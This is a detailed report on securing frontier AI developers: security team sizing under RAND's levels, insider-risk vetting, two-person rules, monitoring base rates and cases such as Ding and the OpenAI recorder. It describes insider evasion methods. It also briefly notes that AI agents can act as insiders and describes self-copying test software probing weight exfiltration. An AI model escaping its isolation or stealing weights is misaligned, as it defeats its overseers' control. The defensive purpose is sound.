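| Insider-risk investigator | In large companies, mainly for fraud and theft | Recruitment, blackmail and planted staff |
| Physical security specialist | Yes | Defence against trained intruders |
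| Counter-surveillance specialist | Rarely | Most of the reason for the job |
| Supplier and compliance officer | Yes | Tampered parts, government-approved facilities |
| Red-team member | Usually hired for a few weeks | Longer attacks that imitate an intelligence service |

### What RAND asks of the team

RAND's benchmarks for protecting model weights include the security team itself. The demands rise steeply at SL3 and again at SL4.

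| Level | Size | Experience and skills | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Possibly one person | Can handle a simple breach and keeps up with security news | Not specified |
| SL2 | Qualified responders on call at all hours, in-house or hired | Looks for flaws particular to its own systems | Management publicly backs security |
| SL3 | 24 people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger | At least one person with hands-on experience of capable state attackers | Reviews sensitive actions before they go ahead |
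| SL4 | About 100 or more | At least ten such people, and experts who can find important zero-days | Veto over network, product and workplace decisions that may weaken security |

The SL3 rule affects small companies most, because 5% of staff exceeds the minimum of 24 people only in a company with more than 480 employees. Larkfield, with 300, would need 24 security staff, or 8% of the company. At SL4 it would need about 100, a third of its employees. It could try to share a team and a site with other small developers. Otherwise it should probably admit that it cannot yet protect its newest model to the level it chose.

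The SL4 figure is misleadingly low for a large company. SL4 includes everything in SL3, so a developer with 6,000 employees still needs the 5% that SL3 requires, or 300 people. These figures, like the numbers of independent layers, are expert judgement, and a well-organised team of 200 may do better than a poorly organised team of 300.

The experience requirement is easier to justify. Staff who have dealt only with criminals are used to attackers who want money quickly. Someone who has worked for or against an intelligence service is more likely to ask why a supplier's engineer keeps visiting, or to keep investigating after a quiet month. RAND accepts experience in either attack or defence at SL3 and wants both at SL4. However, a single experienced person provides limited protection, since they may leave, fall ill or know one country's methods much better than another's.

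Experts in finding zero-days can catch flaws in software the company relies on before a state uses them, and can tell the head of security how much effort an attack would take. AI models now do some of this searching, which may reduce the number of specialists a team needs. Somebody still has to choose where to look, judge which findings matter and get the flaws fixed.

SL4 teams also test continuously whether the weights can get out. RAND suggests placing software in the protected system that keeps trying to copy itself and contact a machine on the internet. If the software ever succeeds, the isolation has failed. People should also try this by hand, because they may think of routes the software does not try.

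### Who can say no

A security rule works only if someone has the authority to refuse exceptions to it. Suppose a Larkfield researcher wants to take weights to a conference for a demonstration. A security engineer should be able to refuse immediately, and the researcher should be able to appeal to the head of security and then to the chief executive. If the chief executive overrules the refusal, the approval should include a reason, a signature and an end date.

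RAND recommends stricter controls on copying the full weights. At SL3, several people must approve each copy, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. No one can authorise a copy alone, which protects the company against a corrupt or deceived head of security as well as a hurried researcher. At SL4, staff should also know how to contact an outside body, such as the FBI, to report suspected access, in case a senior official is involved.

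Stopping a launch is harder because far more money depends on it. A launch concerns the security team when it puts weights on new servers or opens new connections to them. Other teams usually study whether customers might misuse the model. The veto RAND wants at SL4 covers product decisions that may undermine security, even when they matter commercially. Governments can also intervene. According to 80,000 Hours, the US government forced Anthropic to disable Fable, the public version of Mythos, within days of its release.

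The adverts describe a different style of working. Anthropic wants its corporate security engineer to have won people over "through influence and partnership rather than authority", and its regional data-centre lead to achieve results "by shaping decisions, not by blocking them". In a third advert, *Data Center Physical Security Lead*, it praises security that "enables velocity rather than blocking it". This is usually sensible, because people find ways round rules they resent. But RAND says that an SL4 team needs "unreasonable" power to resist developers, product managers and the company's own leaders. A company can combine the two approaches if its engineers rely on persuasion and its head of security has the power to refuse. Adverts for engineers and regional leads do not show whether Anthropic's head of security has that power.

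In practice, reporting lines often decide whether a security team can delay a launch. Suppose Larkfield's head of security reports to the head of product, who has promised investors a launch on Friday. On Wednesday an analyst finds that a contractor still has administrator access to the new servers. The analyst needs ten days to check what the contractor did with it. The head of product can overrule the delay, and also writes the security head's appraisal, sets the security team's budget and decides how much to tell the chief executive about the problem. The head of product could do so in good faith, believing that the risk is small, but is also the person with the most to lose from believing otherwise.

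The usual remedy is to have the head of security report directly to the chief executive. That removes one conflict, but chief executives have deadlines too, so the head of security also needs regular private access to the board or one of its committees. The board should have to agree before anyone dismisses the head of security or sharply cuts the team's budget. The drawback of this independence is that engineers may tell an outsider less about their plans, and the security team may hear about a new system only when it is nearly finished.

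A veto can also make security staff too cautious. The head of security will take the blame for a theft but probably not for a lost month of research, so they have a personal reason to refuse. The company can reduce this problem by limiting the veto to a short list of decisions, such as new copies of the weights, wider access to them and new connections to the machines that store them. It can also require the head of security to answer within two working days and to explain what would change a refusal into an approval.

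### A ten-person institute

A small institute cannot have the kind of team RAND describes for SL3, which would be more than twice the size of its whole staff. An institute of ten that studies countermeasures to pathogens, for example, might have its operations manager serve as security officer one day a week, or 368 hours over 46 working weeks.

The institute could not staff round-the-clock monitoring itself. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one seat always occupied takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and more than five allowing for holidays and illness. The institute therefore has to buy this service, which RAND allows even at SL2. For the same reason, it should rely on large, established providers for its other systems. The officer should spend their time on decisions that outsiders cannot make.

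| Buy | Do in-house | Do not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Email, documents and logins from one large provider | The threat model and the list of who can open what | Model weights, or secret files belonging to partners |
| Centrally managed laptops and a security key for each person | Closing accounts on the day someone leaves | Experimental details that the argument does not need |
| A firm that watches for intrusions day and night | Checking drafts for hazardous detail before anyone shares them | Servers of its own |
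| A yearly test by outsiders, with a lawyer and an incident-response firm on call | Practising what to do, and whom to phone, after a break-in | Old drafts, interview notes and passport scans |

The measures in the third column will usually do the most good for the least money. Staff who need to see a partner's sensitive data can read it on the partner's premises and take away only their conclusions. A state that breaks into the institute's email will then find less of value. Some loss is unavoidable, because a researcher who leaves out experimental details may find it harder to convince a sceptical official.

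The officer might spend four hours a week on accounts, devices and questions from colleagues, and two hours advising on sensitive drafts. That takes 276 hours a year. Two revisions of the threat model would take another 32 hours, and training and drills would take 30, which leaves 30 for emergencies. A real break-in could use up those 30 hours in two days, so the institute should sign its contract with the incident-response firm beforehand.

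A second employee must know the emergency procedure, since the officer does other work four days a week. Staff also need someone to call if they suspect the officer or the director, and the chair of the board is a reasonable choice. 80,000 Hours notes that many AI safety organisations are small and have few people with practical security experience. An operations manager at such an organisation will have no colleague to check security decisions with, so it would be worth paying an independent consultant for a few days a year.

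Small organisations whose product is security may combine several roles in one job. In May 2026 Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed a job at Security Level 5, in the San Francisco Bay Area, for someone to design secure data centres, model threats, attack AI training systems and work with developers and governments on standards. A large developer would divide that work among at least three people.

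### A developer with several thousand staff

For a developer with 6,000 employees that aims for SL4, RAND's 5% rule gives a security team of 300. The division shown here is illustrative, and a real company would adjust the numbers to its threat model.

| Group | People | With experience of state attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Head of security and deputies | 5 | 1 |
| Infrastructure security engineers | 110 | 3 |
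| Corporate security engineers | 35 | 0 |
| Detection and response analysts | 45 | 3 |
| Threat intelligence analysts | 15 | 2 |
| Insider-risk investigators | 15 | 1 |
| Physical security and counter-surveillance | 30 | 1 |
| Supplier and compliance officers | 25 | 1 |
| Red team | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 300 | 14 |

Engineers are the largest group because controls built into the system work every day without relying on an analyst to notice something. Keeping three analysts on duty at all times takes about 16 people. The other 29 write detection rules, build tools and handle incidents that last for weeks. The 30 physical security staff set standards and supervise, and the contract guards are additional. Having 14 people with experience of state attackers, four more than the minimum, keeps the company from falling below its chosen level whenever somebody resigns.

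The head of security would answer to the chief executive and meet a board committee in private every quarter. The red team's reports should go to that committee unedited, because they are in effect an assessment of the head of security's work. Any investigation concerning the head of security should go to the company's chief lawyer.

No public count of the security staff at OpenAI or Anthropic today appears to exist. Anthropic's *Security Engineer Lead*, a listing on a job site, gives the company's size as 5,001 to 10,000 people, though it is a weak source for an exact figure. At that size, the 5% rule would mean roughly 250 to 500 security staff. The few dozen that Ladish described in 2024 would have come to fewer than a hundred after doubling. To meet the rule, the team would need to have grown several times over since then, which it may have done.

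A team of 300 still has to share what it knows. While Linwei Ding was copying Google's files, the computer logs would have contained evidence of the uploads. Misuse of his identity card was the responsibility of whoever controlled building access, and a manager or HR might have been the first to hear of his dealings with a start-up. Any one of these could have had an innocent explanation. Thiergart and colleagues therefore call for an insider-threat programme that brings together information security, personnel security, physical security, HR and lawyers. Whoever runs it needs access to all five sets of records, which makes that person an attractive target too.

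## Reducing the risk from insiders

Insiders already have what an outside attacker must work for, such as a badge, a password and colleagues who answer their questions. An organisation can't lock out the people it depends on, but it can limit each person's access, watch for signs of trouble and make it easy to ask for help. Nearly everyone these measures affect is honest, so security staff have to consider the harm the measures do as well as the thefts they prevent.

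### How insiders arise

A placed candidate works for an outside party from the first day. RAND's experts thought only states could realistically place one, because states have the resources to find someone who can pass the interviews and then wait for that person to reach the right team. The candidate's record will probably look clean, because the intelligence service that sent them expected a background check.

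A state can avoid the wait by recruiting a current employee. According to FBI agent Wu's (2019) sworn complaint in the Twitter case, Saudi contacts cultivated two employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, after Twitter had hired them. A recruiter may offer money, praise or a good job in the employee's home country, or threaten a relative. Early requests can be so harmless that the employee barely notices the first harmful one.

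People who leave for a rival often take work they regard as their own. They may have no government ties and mean no harm, but a state can still get the material by buying from the rival, investing in it or breaking into it.

Careless staff want only to get their work done. They send a file to a personal account to finish it at the weekend, or explain a new training method too fully at a party. They also make deliberate theft harder to see, because if 300 engineers routinely use personal accounts, the one who is stealing does not stand out. (AI agents can act as insiders too, as the threat model should record.)

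One person can be in several of these situations over time. An engineer who once broke a rule for convenience may later face a recruiter who threatens to report the violation.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding's job gave him access to the Google data-centre files that he copied to a personal account over about a year. According to the federal indictment of March 2024, he avoided immediate detection by pasting text from the files into a notes program on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. A monitoring system that looks for known confidential files may not recognise the same text in a new document. Ding also did not tell Google about his dealings with two Chinese start-ups.

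The indictment says that Google noticed a further upload in December 2023, made while Ding was in China. Ding told a company investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the material. Within a week he had booked a one-way ticket to Beijing, and he resigned on 26 December. Google did not cut off his access or search his past activity until a few days later, when it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a company. The search revealed the earlier uploads. He was sentenced to just under a year for the trade-secret convictions, which he is appealing.

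The December interview was probably Google's best chance. Ding gave a plausible explanation for one upload, but a search of the previous two years' logs would have shown whether he had made others. Google might have done that search before he downloaded the files to his own computer later that month. Investigators should therefore check innocent explanations, however likely they are to be true.

### Limiting access and vetting staff

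Limiting access is the most dependable defence because it works equally well against a spy, a disgruntled engineer and someone who leaves a laptop on a train. Managers should have to state what access each person needs for their current work, and permissions should expire when the project ends. The limits should cover not only code but also calendars and chat histories, which an insider can use to find out when and where colleagues will discuss a secret.

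How much vetting a job requires should depend on the access it still has. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues has the company assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on its access to protected models and the systems that guard them.

| Level | Checks before access | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (ordinary corporate access) | Detailed disclosure form | Confidentiality agreement and monitoring |
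| SenL-2 | The same form | The same terms |
| SenL-3 | The same form | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Form, plus interviews with the employee and referees | Also giving notice of travel; two-person approval |
| SenL-5 (custodians of model weights) | Form and interviews | Also special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

The form is based on the one that applicants for US government security clearances fill in. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, and also when someone moves to a more sensitive job. Monitoring also increases with the level, from occasional criminal-record checks and account audits to close observation of what custodians do in the most restricted systems.

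This scheme works better for protecting weights than for protecting ideas. A product engineer who never touches a model's weights might be assigned a low level and still work a few steps from the room where executives discuss the company's plans. A developer that wants to protect its ideas should also grade jobs by the conversations people can overhear.

Thiergart and colleagues describe the levels as the closest a private company can feasibly get to government clearance, and they doubt that this is strong enough. A company can use only sources that private employers may lawfully consult, so it cannot ask an intelligence service whether an applicant's referee is a known recruiter. The draft therefore suggests that developers may need classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information, or new laws.

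The US government has authorized some agencies to help AI companies vet personnel. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued in June 2026, directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models. This help may include "assisting with personnel vetting", but the provision doesn't specify how quickly a company would get an answer or what the agency would check.

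The government could also help where state law makes it harder to vet candidates. When a Californian employer pays an outside firm for an investigative report on a candidate, the employer must describe the inquiry, get written consent and let the candidate request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the US Senate that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not be shared with the candidate. *Just Security* suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation, and that Congress could override the state procedures for a narrow set of jobs.

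Any mistake would then harm the candidate. If an agency confuses someone with another person of the same name, they can't correct a file they never see. If companies use secret recommendations, candidates need a way to appeal to someone who can read the file and has no part in the hiring decision. Even with full government vetting, companies would still need the other controls. Aldrich Ames, who spied for Moscow, and Edward Snowden, who took secret files to journalists, both held American clearances.

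### Applying the two-person rule

A two-person rule limits the damage when vetting fails. Thiergart and colleagues apply it to important operations on protected models and require at least one of the two people to be a SenL-5 custodian. They also require two authorised people in the shielded areas at all times. Anyone below SenL-5, including a supplier's engineer, needs an escort. The computer should enforce the two-person rule where possible, for example by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone.

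Requiring two people's cooperation to copy the weights can greatly reduce the risk from insiders. Suppose each of 20 custodians has an independent 1% chance of secretly working for an outsider in a given year. If any one of them can copy the weights alone, there is about an 18% chance that the group contains someone willing and able to do it. If copying takes two people, the chance that the group contains at least two people working for outsiders is about 1.7%.

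It is optimistic to assume that custodians are recruited independently, because a state that has recruited one can use that person to identify and approach another. Pairing custodians at random for each operation makes it harder for two conspirators to act together, especially when the dangerous operations are rare. Two conspirators among 20 custodians have a 1 in 190 chance of being paired for any one operation. If the company makes one copy a month, they have about a 6% chance of working together within a year, but with 200 operations a year the chance rises to about 65%.

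The second person also has to understand what the first is doing. A colleague who approves 40 requests an afternoon provides little protection. At Larkfield, a request to copy weights might state the destination, the reason and the deletion date, and the approver would check the destination personally. Staff should also know in advance who the second person will be in an emergency, such as a fire at two in the morning that threatens the only copy.

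### Monitoring when insiders are rare

Monitoring has to find a few guilty people among thousands of innocent ones. Consider a developer with 3,000 staff, of whom three are insiders. Its alarm catches 90% of insiders and wrongly flags only 1% of everybody else, which sounds excellent. On average it flags

0.9 × 3 = 2.7 insiders and 0.01 × 2,997 ≈ 30 innocent people.

That makes about 33 flags, of which fewer than three are correct on average. A flagged employee has only about an 8% chance of being an insider, so a manager who suspends everyone flagged will suspend about eleven innocent employees for every insider. The alarm also has about a 27% chance of missing at least one of the three insiders.

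The company can improve these odds by checking the flagged people in a second way or by watching fewer people. The second row of this table shows the result if the second check also catches 90% of insiders and wrongly keeps 10% of innocent people under suspicion. The third row shows the result if the company applies only the original alarm, and only to the 200 people with the most sensitive access, and two of the three insiders are among them.

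| Method | Insiders flagged | Innocent people flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm for all 3,000 staff | 2.7 | 30 | 8% |
| The same alarm, then a second check | 2.4 | 3 | 45% |
| The same alarm for 200 sensitive posts | 1.8 | 2 | 48% |

The second check only helps this much if its mistakes differ from those of the first. If the alarm flags an engineer for downloading 5,000 files on a Sunday, a record showing that her team was moving to a new server that weekend would explain the download, while another program that checks whether the number is unusual would only repeat the first check. Limiting access also makes the third method easier to use, because a company with fewer sensitive posts has fewer false alarms to investigate.

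Nobody knows how accurate such an alarm would be at a real developer. A company confirms too few insiders to measure what share its alarm catches, though red-team members can imitate a theft to see whether anyone notices. False alarms are easier to count. If the alarm wrongly flags 1% of honest employees each month and its errors are independent, an honest employee has about a 45% chance of being flagged at least once in five years, and most staff will know a colleague who has been flagged.

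Technical records show only part of a person's situation. The US government standard that Thiergart and colleagues build on reports compelling evidence that lasting disgruntlement and conflicts with colleagues often precede some types of insider crime. It recommends using HR records to focus the monitoring, but warns that this raises significant privacy concerns. Many people quarrel with their managers, so the base-rate problem is even worse here than with downloads.

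Staff should know which work systems the company monitors, and the company should leave their private accounts and families alone unless it has a specific reason to investigate. Two people should be required to open a named person's file, and they should record why they opened it. Without that record, an investigator could look up a former partner or someone who criticized a manager, which is itself a misuse of legitimate access.

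### Supporting staff under pressure

A foreign intelligence recruiter can exploit an employee's debts, or the fact that police in another country have visited the employee's parents. The company wants to hear about such problems before the recruiter makes a second approach. Employees' willingness to report them depends largely on how the company treated the last person who did. If people are fired for admitting to gambling debts, others will hide theirs, and a blackmailer can then threaten to expose them.

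A company can offer employees confidential financial advice, legal help with immigration, and a contact in security who does not decide promotions. When an employee reports being approached by a suspected foreign agent, the contact should thank them, take over any further communication, and move them off sensitive work only if the danger requires it. An employee who is moved should keep their pay and the right to return. An amnesty for small, promptly reported mistakes also helps, because a person who has confessed to sending a file home is harder to blackmail over it.

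This support can't stop a candidate whom a state has placed, and a recruited employee who is happy with the money won't ask for it. But the support is cheap compared with surveillance, and it improves the lives of employees who would never have stolen anything.

### Investigating: the recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, who joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025, has pleaded not guilty to secretly recording conversations there. Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, an Israeli account of the criminal complaint, says that between 17 August and 16 September 2026 he used an AI productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, including where outside partners met OpenAI staff. Cameras recorded him near one executive conference room eight times in September. According to the L.A. Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI*, somebody also used a chatbot account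 linked to his wife to ask how to build and encrypt an audio recorder.

On 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in that room. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says that it was hidden in toilet paper and that OpenAI estimated it was installed around 28 September. OpenAI called the device "sophisticated", but the complaint, according to the L.A. Times, describes a type of circuit board that sells for $24.

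The room had no camera, so OpenAI installed one. On 5 October it recorded Alfozan apparently checking behind the television. The same day, security staff searched a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet, his identity card and a similar recorder. FBI agents arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket, and OpenAI dismissed him that day, according to The National. His lawyer replied that the ticket was "prepaid" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*).

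OpenAI says its AI models helped it understand a recording device planted in its office and identify the employee who planted it. Freedom Bunker's *OpenAI Says Employee Planted “Sophisticated” Recording Device In Office* (2026) points out that nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and that badge logs or cameras might have done the same.

Routine searches may have worked less well than the discovery of the device after two days suggests. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of Financial Times reporting, reports that prosecutors later said Alfozan's laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings and that he had recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September. If they are right, the recording began well before 28 September. Weekly searches that never miss anything will find a recorder three and a half days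 after its installation on average, but an insider who knows the timetable can remove it the evening before a search. Searches should therefore come at irregular times.

The charge is much narrower than the headlines suggest. World Journal's *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴* reports that a grand jury indicted the former OpenAI engineer on 27 October on one count of illegally intercepting conversations. The maximum sentence is five years. Nobody has charged him with spying or stealing trade secrets, and OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly obtained model weights, source code or customer data. According to Antena 3, his lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer with no malicious intent and say that the government has produced no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence.

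Prosecutors have stressed his Saudi contacts. They said in a memo, summarised in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, that a member of the royal family had urged him to come home and join an AI initiative there, and that he had agreed but wanted to wait until his stock vested. An invitation to work in one's own country is not a request for secrets, and in November the prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

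The latest hearing, on 24 November, left it partly unclear what the authorities think Alfozan had. A prosecutor said that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October because Alfozan might flee, ordered his release on a $1 million bond and remarked, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." Alfozan must wear a GPS monitor, obey a curfew and stay in northern California. Infobae's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026) adds that he may not contact OpenAI's employees. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

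OpenAI kept Alfozan on the staff for at least four days after the camera had given it strong grounds for suspicion. An employer in this position faces a hard choice. It can wait while it collects evidence and brings in the police, which risks another theft, or confront the suspect at once, which stops the access but may let the suspect escape. In the Twitter case, Alzabarah never stood trial. Prosecutors said he had looked up data on thousands of users and flown to Saudi Arabia the day after the company confronted him.

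While a company investigates an employee, it can reduce the risk by withdrawing their permissions in stages. It might start with the ability to copy files in bulk, present the change as routine maintenance for the whole team, and leave email until last. The few people who know of the inquiry should include a lawyer, and the company should assign one of them to look for an innocent explanation. If that person finds one, the employee's record should show that the inquiry cleared them.

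### Managing departures

The weeks around a resignation deserve extra attention, because people then have a reason to take things and a deadline for doing so. When someone gives notice, the security team should review their downloads for the past several months and reduce their access to what the handover requires. On the last day, it should collect their devices and close all their accounts, including those at outside suppliers. A long leave needs similar treatment, because an employee on leave rarely needs access to unreleased work. Alfozan, for example, was due to start two months of parental leave in October.

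Reviewing employees' activity only when they resign can leave a theft undiscovered for months. Ding finished his main uploads eight months before he gave notice, so a check of his last 30 days would have missed them. Larkfield could keep a year or two of logs on its most sensitive files and ask staff every year about outside jobs and companies they have founded.

Managers also need to talk clearly with people who are leaving about what they may keep. Some may believe that code they wrote belongs to them, and the conversation will prevent some thefts and most misunderstandings. The company cannot remove what they remember. Thiergart and colleagues would restrict what custodians may do after they leave, but such limits can make it hard for people to change jobs, and Californian courts generally refuse to enforce agreements not to join a competitor. Paying someone to spend three months away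 from the field while their knowledge becomes outdated is fairer and more likely to work.

### Nationality and lost talent

Some officials would prefer to keep foreign staff away from the most capable models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access, Just Security reports. After negotiations, the department lifted the controls on 30 June, but only for those two models. It could impose similar controls on another developer.

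Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Defence and chip companies have long handled this with written plans that set out who may see what. AI developers face an added difficulty because a model can produce controlled information on request, so *Just Security* recommends that they log employees' prompts and the model's responses.

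Excluding foreigners would seriously harm American AI research. *Just Security* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 had been born or educated abroad. It also cites a count in which 38% of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China. Researchers who cannot work freely in America can take their knowledge to its competitors, and China actively recruits them.

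Nationality is also a poor test of who will steal. If 600 of the 3,000 staff in the earlier example come from one rival state, and two of the three insiders are among them, an employee from that state is eight times as likely to be an insider as one from elsewhere. But 598 of the 600 have done nothing wrong. Excluding all 600 would still leave one insider in place, and the rival could recruit its next one from another group. A ban on foreign persons would not have covered Alfozan, who has been a permanent resident since 2020, because US export rules do not treat permanent residents as foreign persons.

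Ignoring foreign ties altogether would also be a mistake, since some governments do threaten relatives or appeal to their citizens' loyalty. *Just Security* recommends looking at a person's contacts and conduct, which American arms-export rules already allow in certain cases. Employers would ask about regular travel to particular countries, business interests there, and continuing contact with officials. Most staff would need only basic checks, while those who could move model weights or switch off safeguards would face the closest review. Asking everyone in a given job the same questions is fairer and may also catch citizens with secret foreign income.

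This does not remove the unfairness completely. A Chinese or Saudi engineer with elderly parents in their home country will have more to declare than one from Ohio, and may wait longer for access and promotion. The employer can at least set a deadline for decisions, give reasons where possible and compare approval rates between groups.

### When secrecy silences warnings

Security rules can also discourage people from reporting that the company itself is doing something dangerous. In the weeks before it announced the Alfozan case, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said it dismissed them for "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Freedom Bunker. In an open letter, the three denied mishandling information or leaking to the press, and warned that abrupt dismissals were chilling the company's open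 culture. OpenAI replied in a memo that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". According to Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026), the company accused them of a "significant breach of trust" and of violating clear policies. Nothing public connects the three researchers with the recording device in the Alfozan case.

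Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without knowing which files the researchers opened, what the rules allowed and how OpenAI treated others who did the same. The company can't publish all of that without exposing the information it wants to protect. An honest investigation and a reprisal could therefore look much the same from outside. Other employees have to guess which one they have seen, and some will decide to say less.

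An alarm for unusual access will flag safety researchers more often than most staff, because their work takes them into other teams' test results and incident reports. They are also the most likely to find problems the company would rather not hear about. But concern for safety doesn't entitle an employee to copy whatever they like, and a spy could claim the same motive.

An independent reviewer could help both the company and employees who raise safety concerns. Before dismissing such an employee, the company could show the evidence to someone outside the management chain, such as a retired judge with permission to read the files. The reviewer would publish only whether the company had applied its rules to that employee as it does to everyone else. Confidentiality agreements should also say plainly that staff may take concerns to the board or a regulator, and the company should give them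 a secure way to do so on its own systems. Staff could then show a regulator the original document and would not need to take a copy home.

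## Detecting and answering a state intrusion

Vetting and access limits make theft harder, but a state that keeps trying may still get in. Its operators will try to stay unnoticed, since every extra week lets them copy more. Defenders have to find them before they reach the most valuable assets, and remove them completely so they can't continue through another account. Defenders should learn what they can from each attempt, because the same attackers will probably be back.

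### An intrusion as a chain of stages

Much of today's practice goes back to work at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin argued that conventional incident response makes two mistakes against a persistent attacker: it starts only after a break-in, and it treats the break-in as the result of a fixable flaw. A spy shut out by one repair will come back by exploiting another flaw.

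In intelligence-led defence, defenders collect evidence about particular attackers and use it to decide what to look for and what to block. This works because an intruder has to get through a series of stages, so stopping any one of them stops that attempt. It also works because attackers reuse their tools, since building new ones each time would be expensive.

One example is three attempts to break into Lockheed Martin's network in March 2009. On 3 March, five employees received an email, apparently from someone at an aeronautics institute, with a PDF that exploited a flaw in Adobe's software. Adobe had announced the flaw but did not release a patch until a week later. A similar email about a missile-defence conference came the next day. The third email, on 23 March, had the subject "Celebrities Without Makeup" and a PowerPoint file that exploited a zero-day flaw. Microsoft acknowledged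 that flaw ten days later and patched it in May.

| Stage | What the intruder does | Third attempt compared with the earlier two |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Chooses targets and studies them | New recipients |
| Weaponisation | Packs an exploit and a remote-access program into a file | Same method of scrambling the program, new key |
| Delivery | Gets the file to the victim | New sender and subject, but the same internet address as the second attempt |
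| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to run the program | A new zero-day |
| Installation | Sets up lasting access | Identical program |
| Command and control | Directs the program from outside | Same server |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, alters or moves deeper into the network | Never reached |

Lockheed's analysts recognised the third attempt by the parts that had not changed, so the attackers' new zero-day did not help them. The analysts knew what to look for only because they had studied the emails they blocked three weeks earlier, working out what each attachment would have installed and which server it would have contacted. When defenders discover an intrusion at a late stage, they need to work backwards to find out how the attackers got in.

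The case is a single success, chosen by the company that achieved it. Hutchins and colleagues also claim that such attackers have "no inherent advantage" over defenders, which is true only while the attackers keep reusing something that defenders can see. Kutscher (2026) heads consulting at Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins. He writes in *M-Trends 2026* that relying on fixed clues such as known addresses is no longer enough, because attackers change them quickly, and he recommends looking for unusual behaviour instead. He also estimates that the first attack on a flaw comes, on average, seven days before the repair is released.

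The seven stages are also a poor fit for an intruder who has a working password and needs no malicious file. Lockheed faced such an intruder in 2011, a few months after thieves broke into RSA, which made Lockheed's SecurID login devices. Staff at first took the intruder for a new colleague. "We almost missed it," Lockheed's director of cybersecurity said in Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013).

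### Catalogues of known methods

ATT&CK, a public catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE, is much more detailed than the chain. It lists the goals that intruders pursue, such as stealing passwords or moving to another machine, and under each goal the techniques that real attackers have used. MITRE's ATLAS does the same for attacks on AI systems, including the poisoning of training data. Because the names are shared, an analyst at one company can search their own logs for the techniques named in another company's warning. A team can also mark which techniques in the catalogue it would notice.

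That exercise can make a developer look safer than it is. A developer that can detect 180 of 200 listed techniques has 90% coverage, but an intruder may need only a few of the other 20. The catalogues also omit new methods until someone catches an attacker using them and publishes the details. RAND drew on both catalogues for its 2024 list of attack vectors but did not adopt their structure, because it wanted to focus on the theft of model weights. A security team can do the same by starting from its own weights and asking how someone could steal them, including by methods that neither catalogue lists.

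### How long intruders stay

The best-known figures on detection come from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report*, which covers the firm's investigations during 2025. The median intruder went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage cases and for North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs under false identities. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a remote-access program that attackers hide on equipment such as routers, lasted 393 days on average.

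Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days. The espionage victims took a median of 122 days to detect the intruder, so with 90-day logs, at least half of them would have deleted the record of how the intruder got in before they knew about the intrusion. They might then have to assume that the intruder took everything within reach. Keeping logs for two years is cheap by comparison, provided that the company stores them where an intruder can't erase them.

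Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. Outsiders told them in 34%, and the attacker told them in the remaining 14%, as criminals who want a ransom normally do. A spy will not announce the theft, so an organisation worried about state attackers depends on its own analysts and on warnings from outsiders. It should ensure that outsiders can reach its security team at night.

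These figures cover only discovered intrusions that one firm investigated. They omit intrusions nobody has found, so the true median for espionage is probably higher. Mandiant thinks the rise from 11 to 14 days probably reflects the number of espionage and North Korean cases in the data, so it does not show that defenders are getting worse.

### Google in 2009

In mid-December 2009 Google detected an attack on its corporate network and found that the intruders had stolen intellectual property. The campaign, now known as Operation Aurora, had been under way since mid-2009, according to Middleton's *Operation Aurora*.

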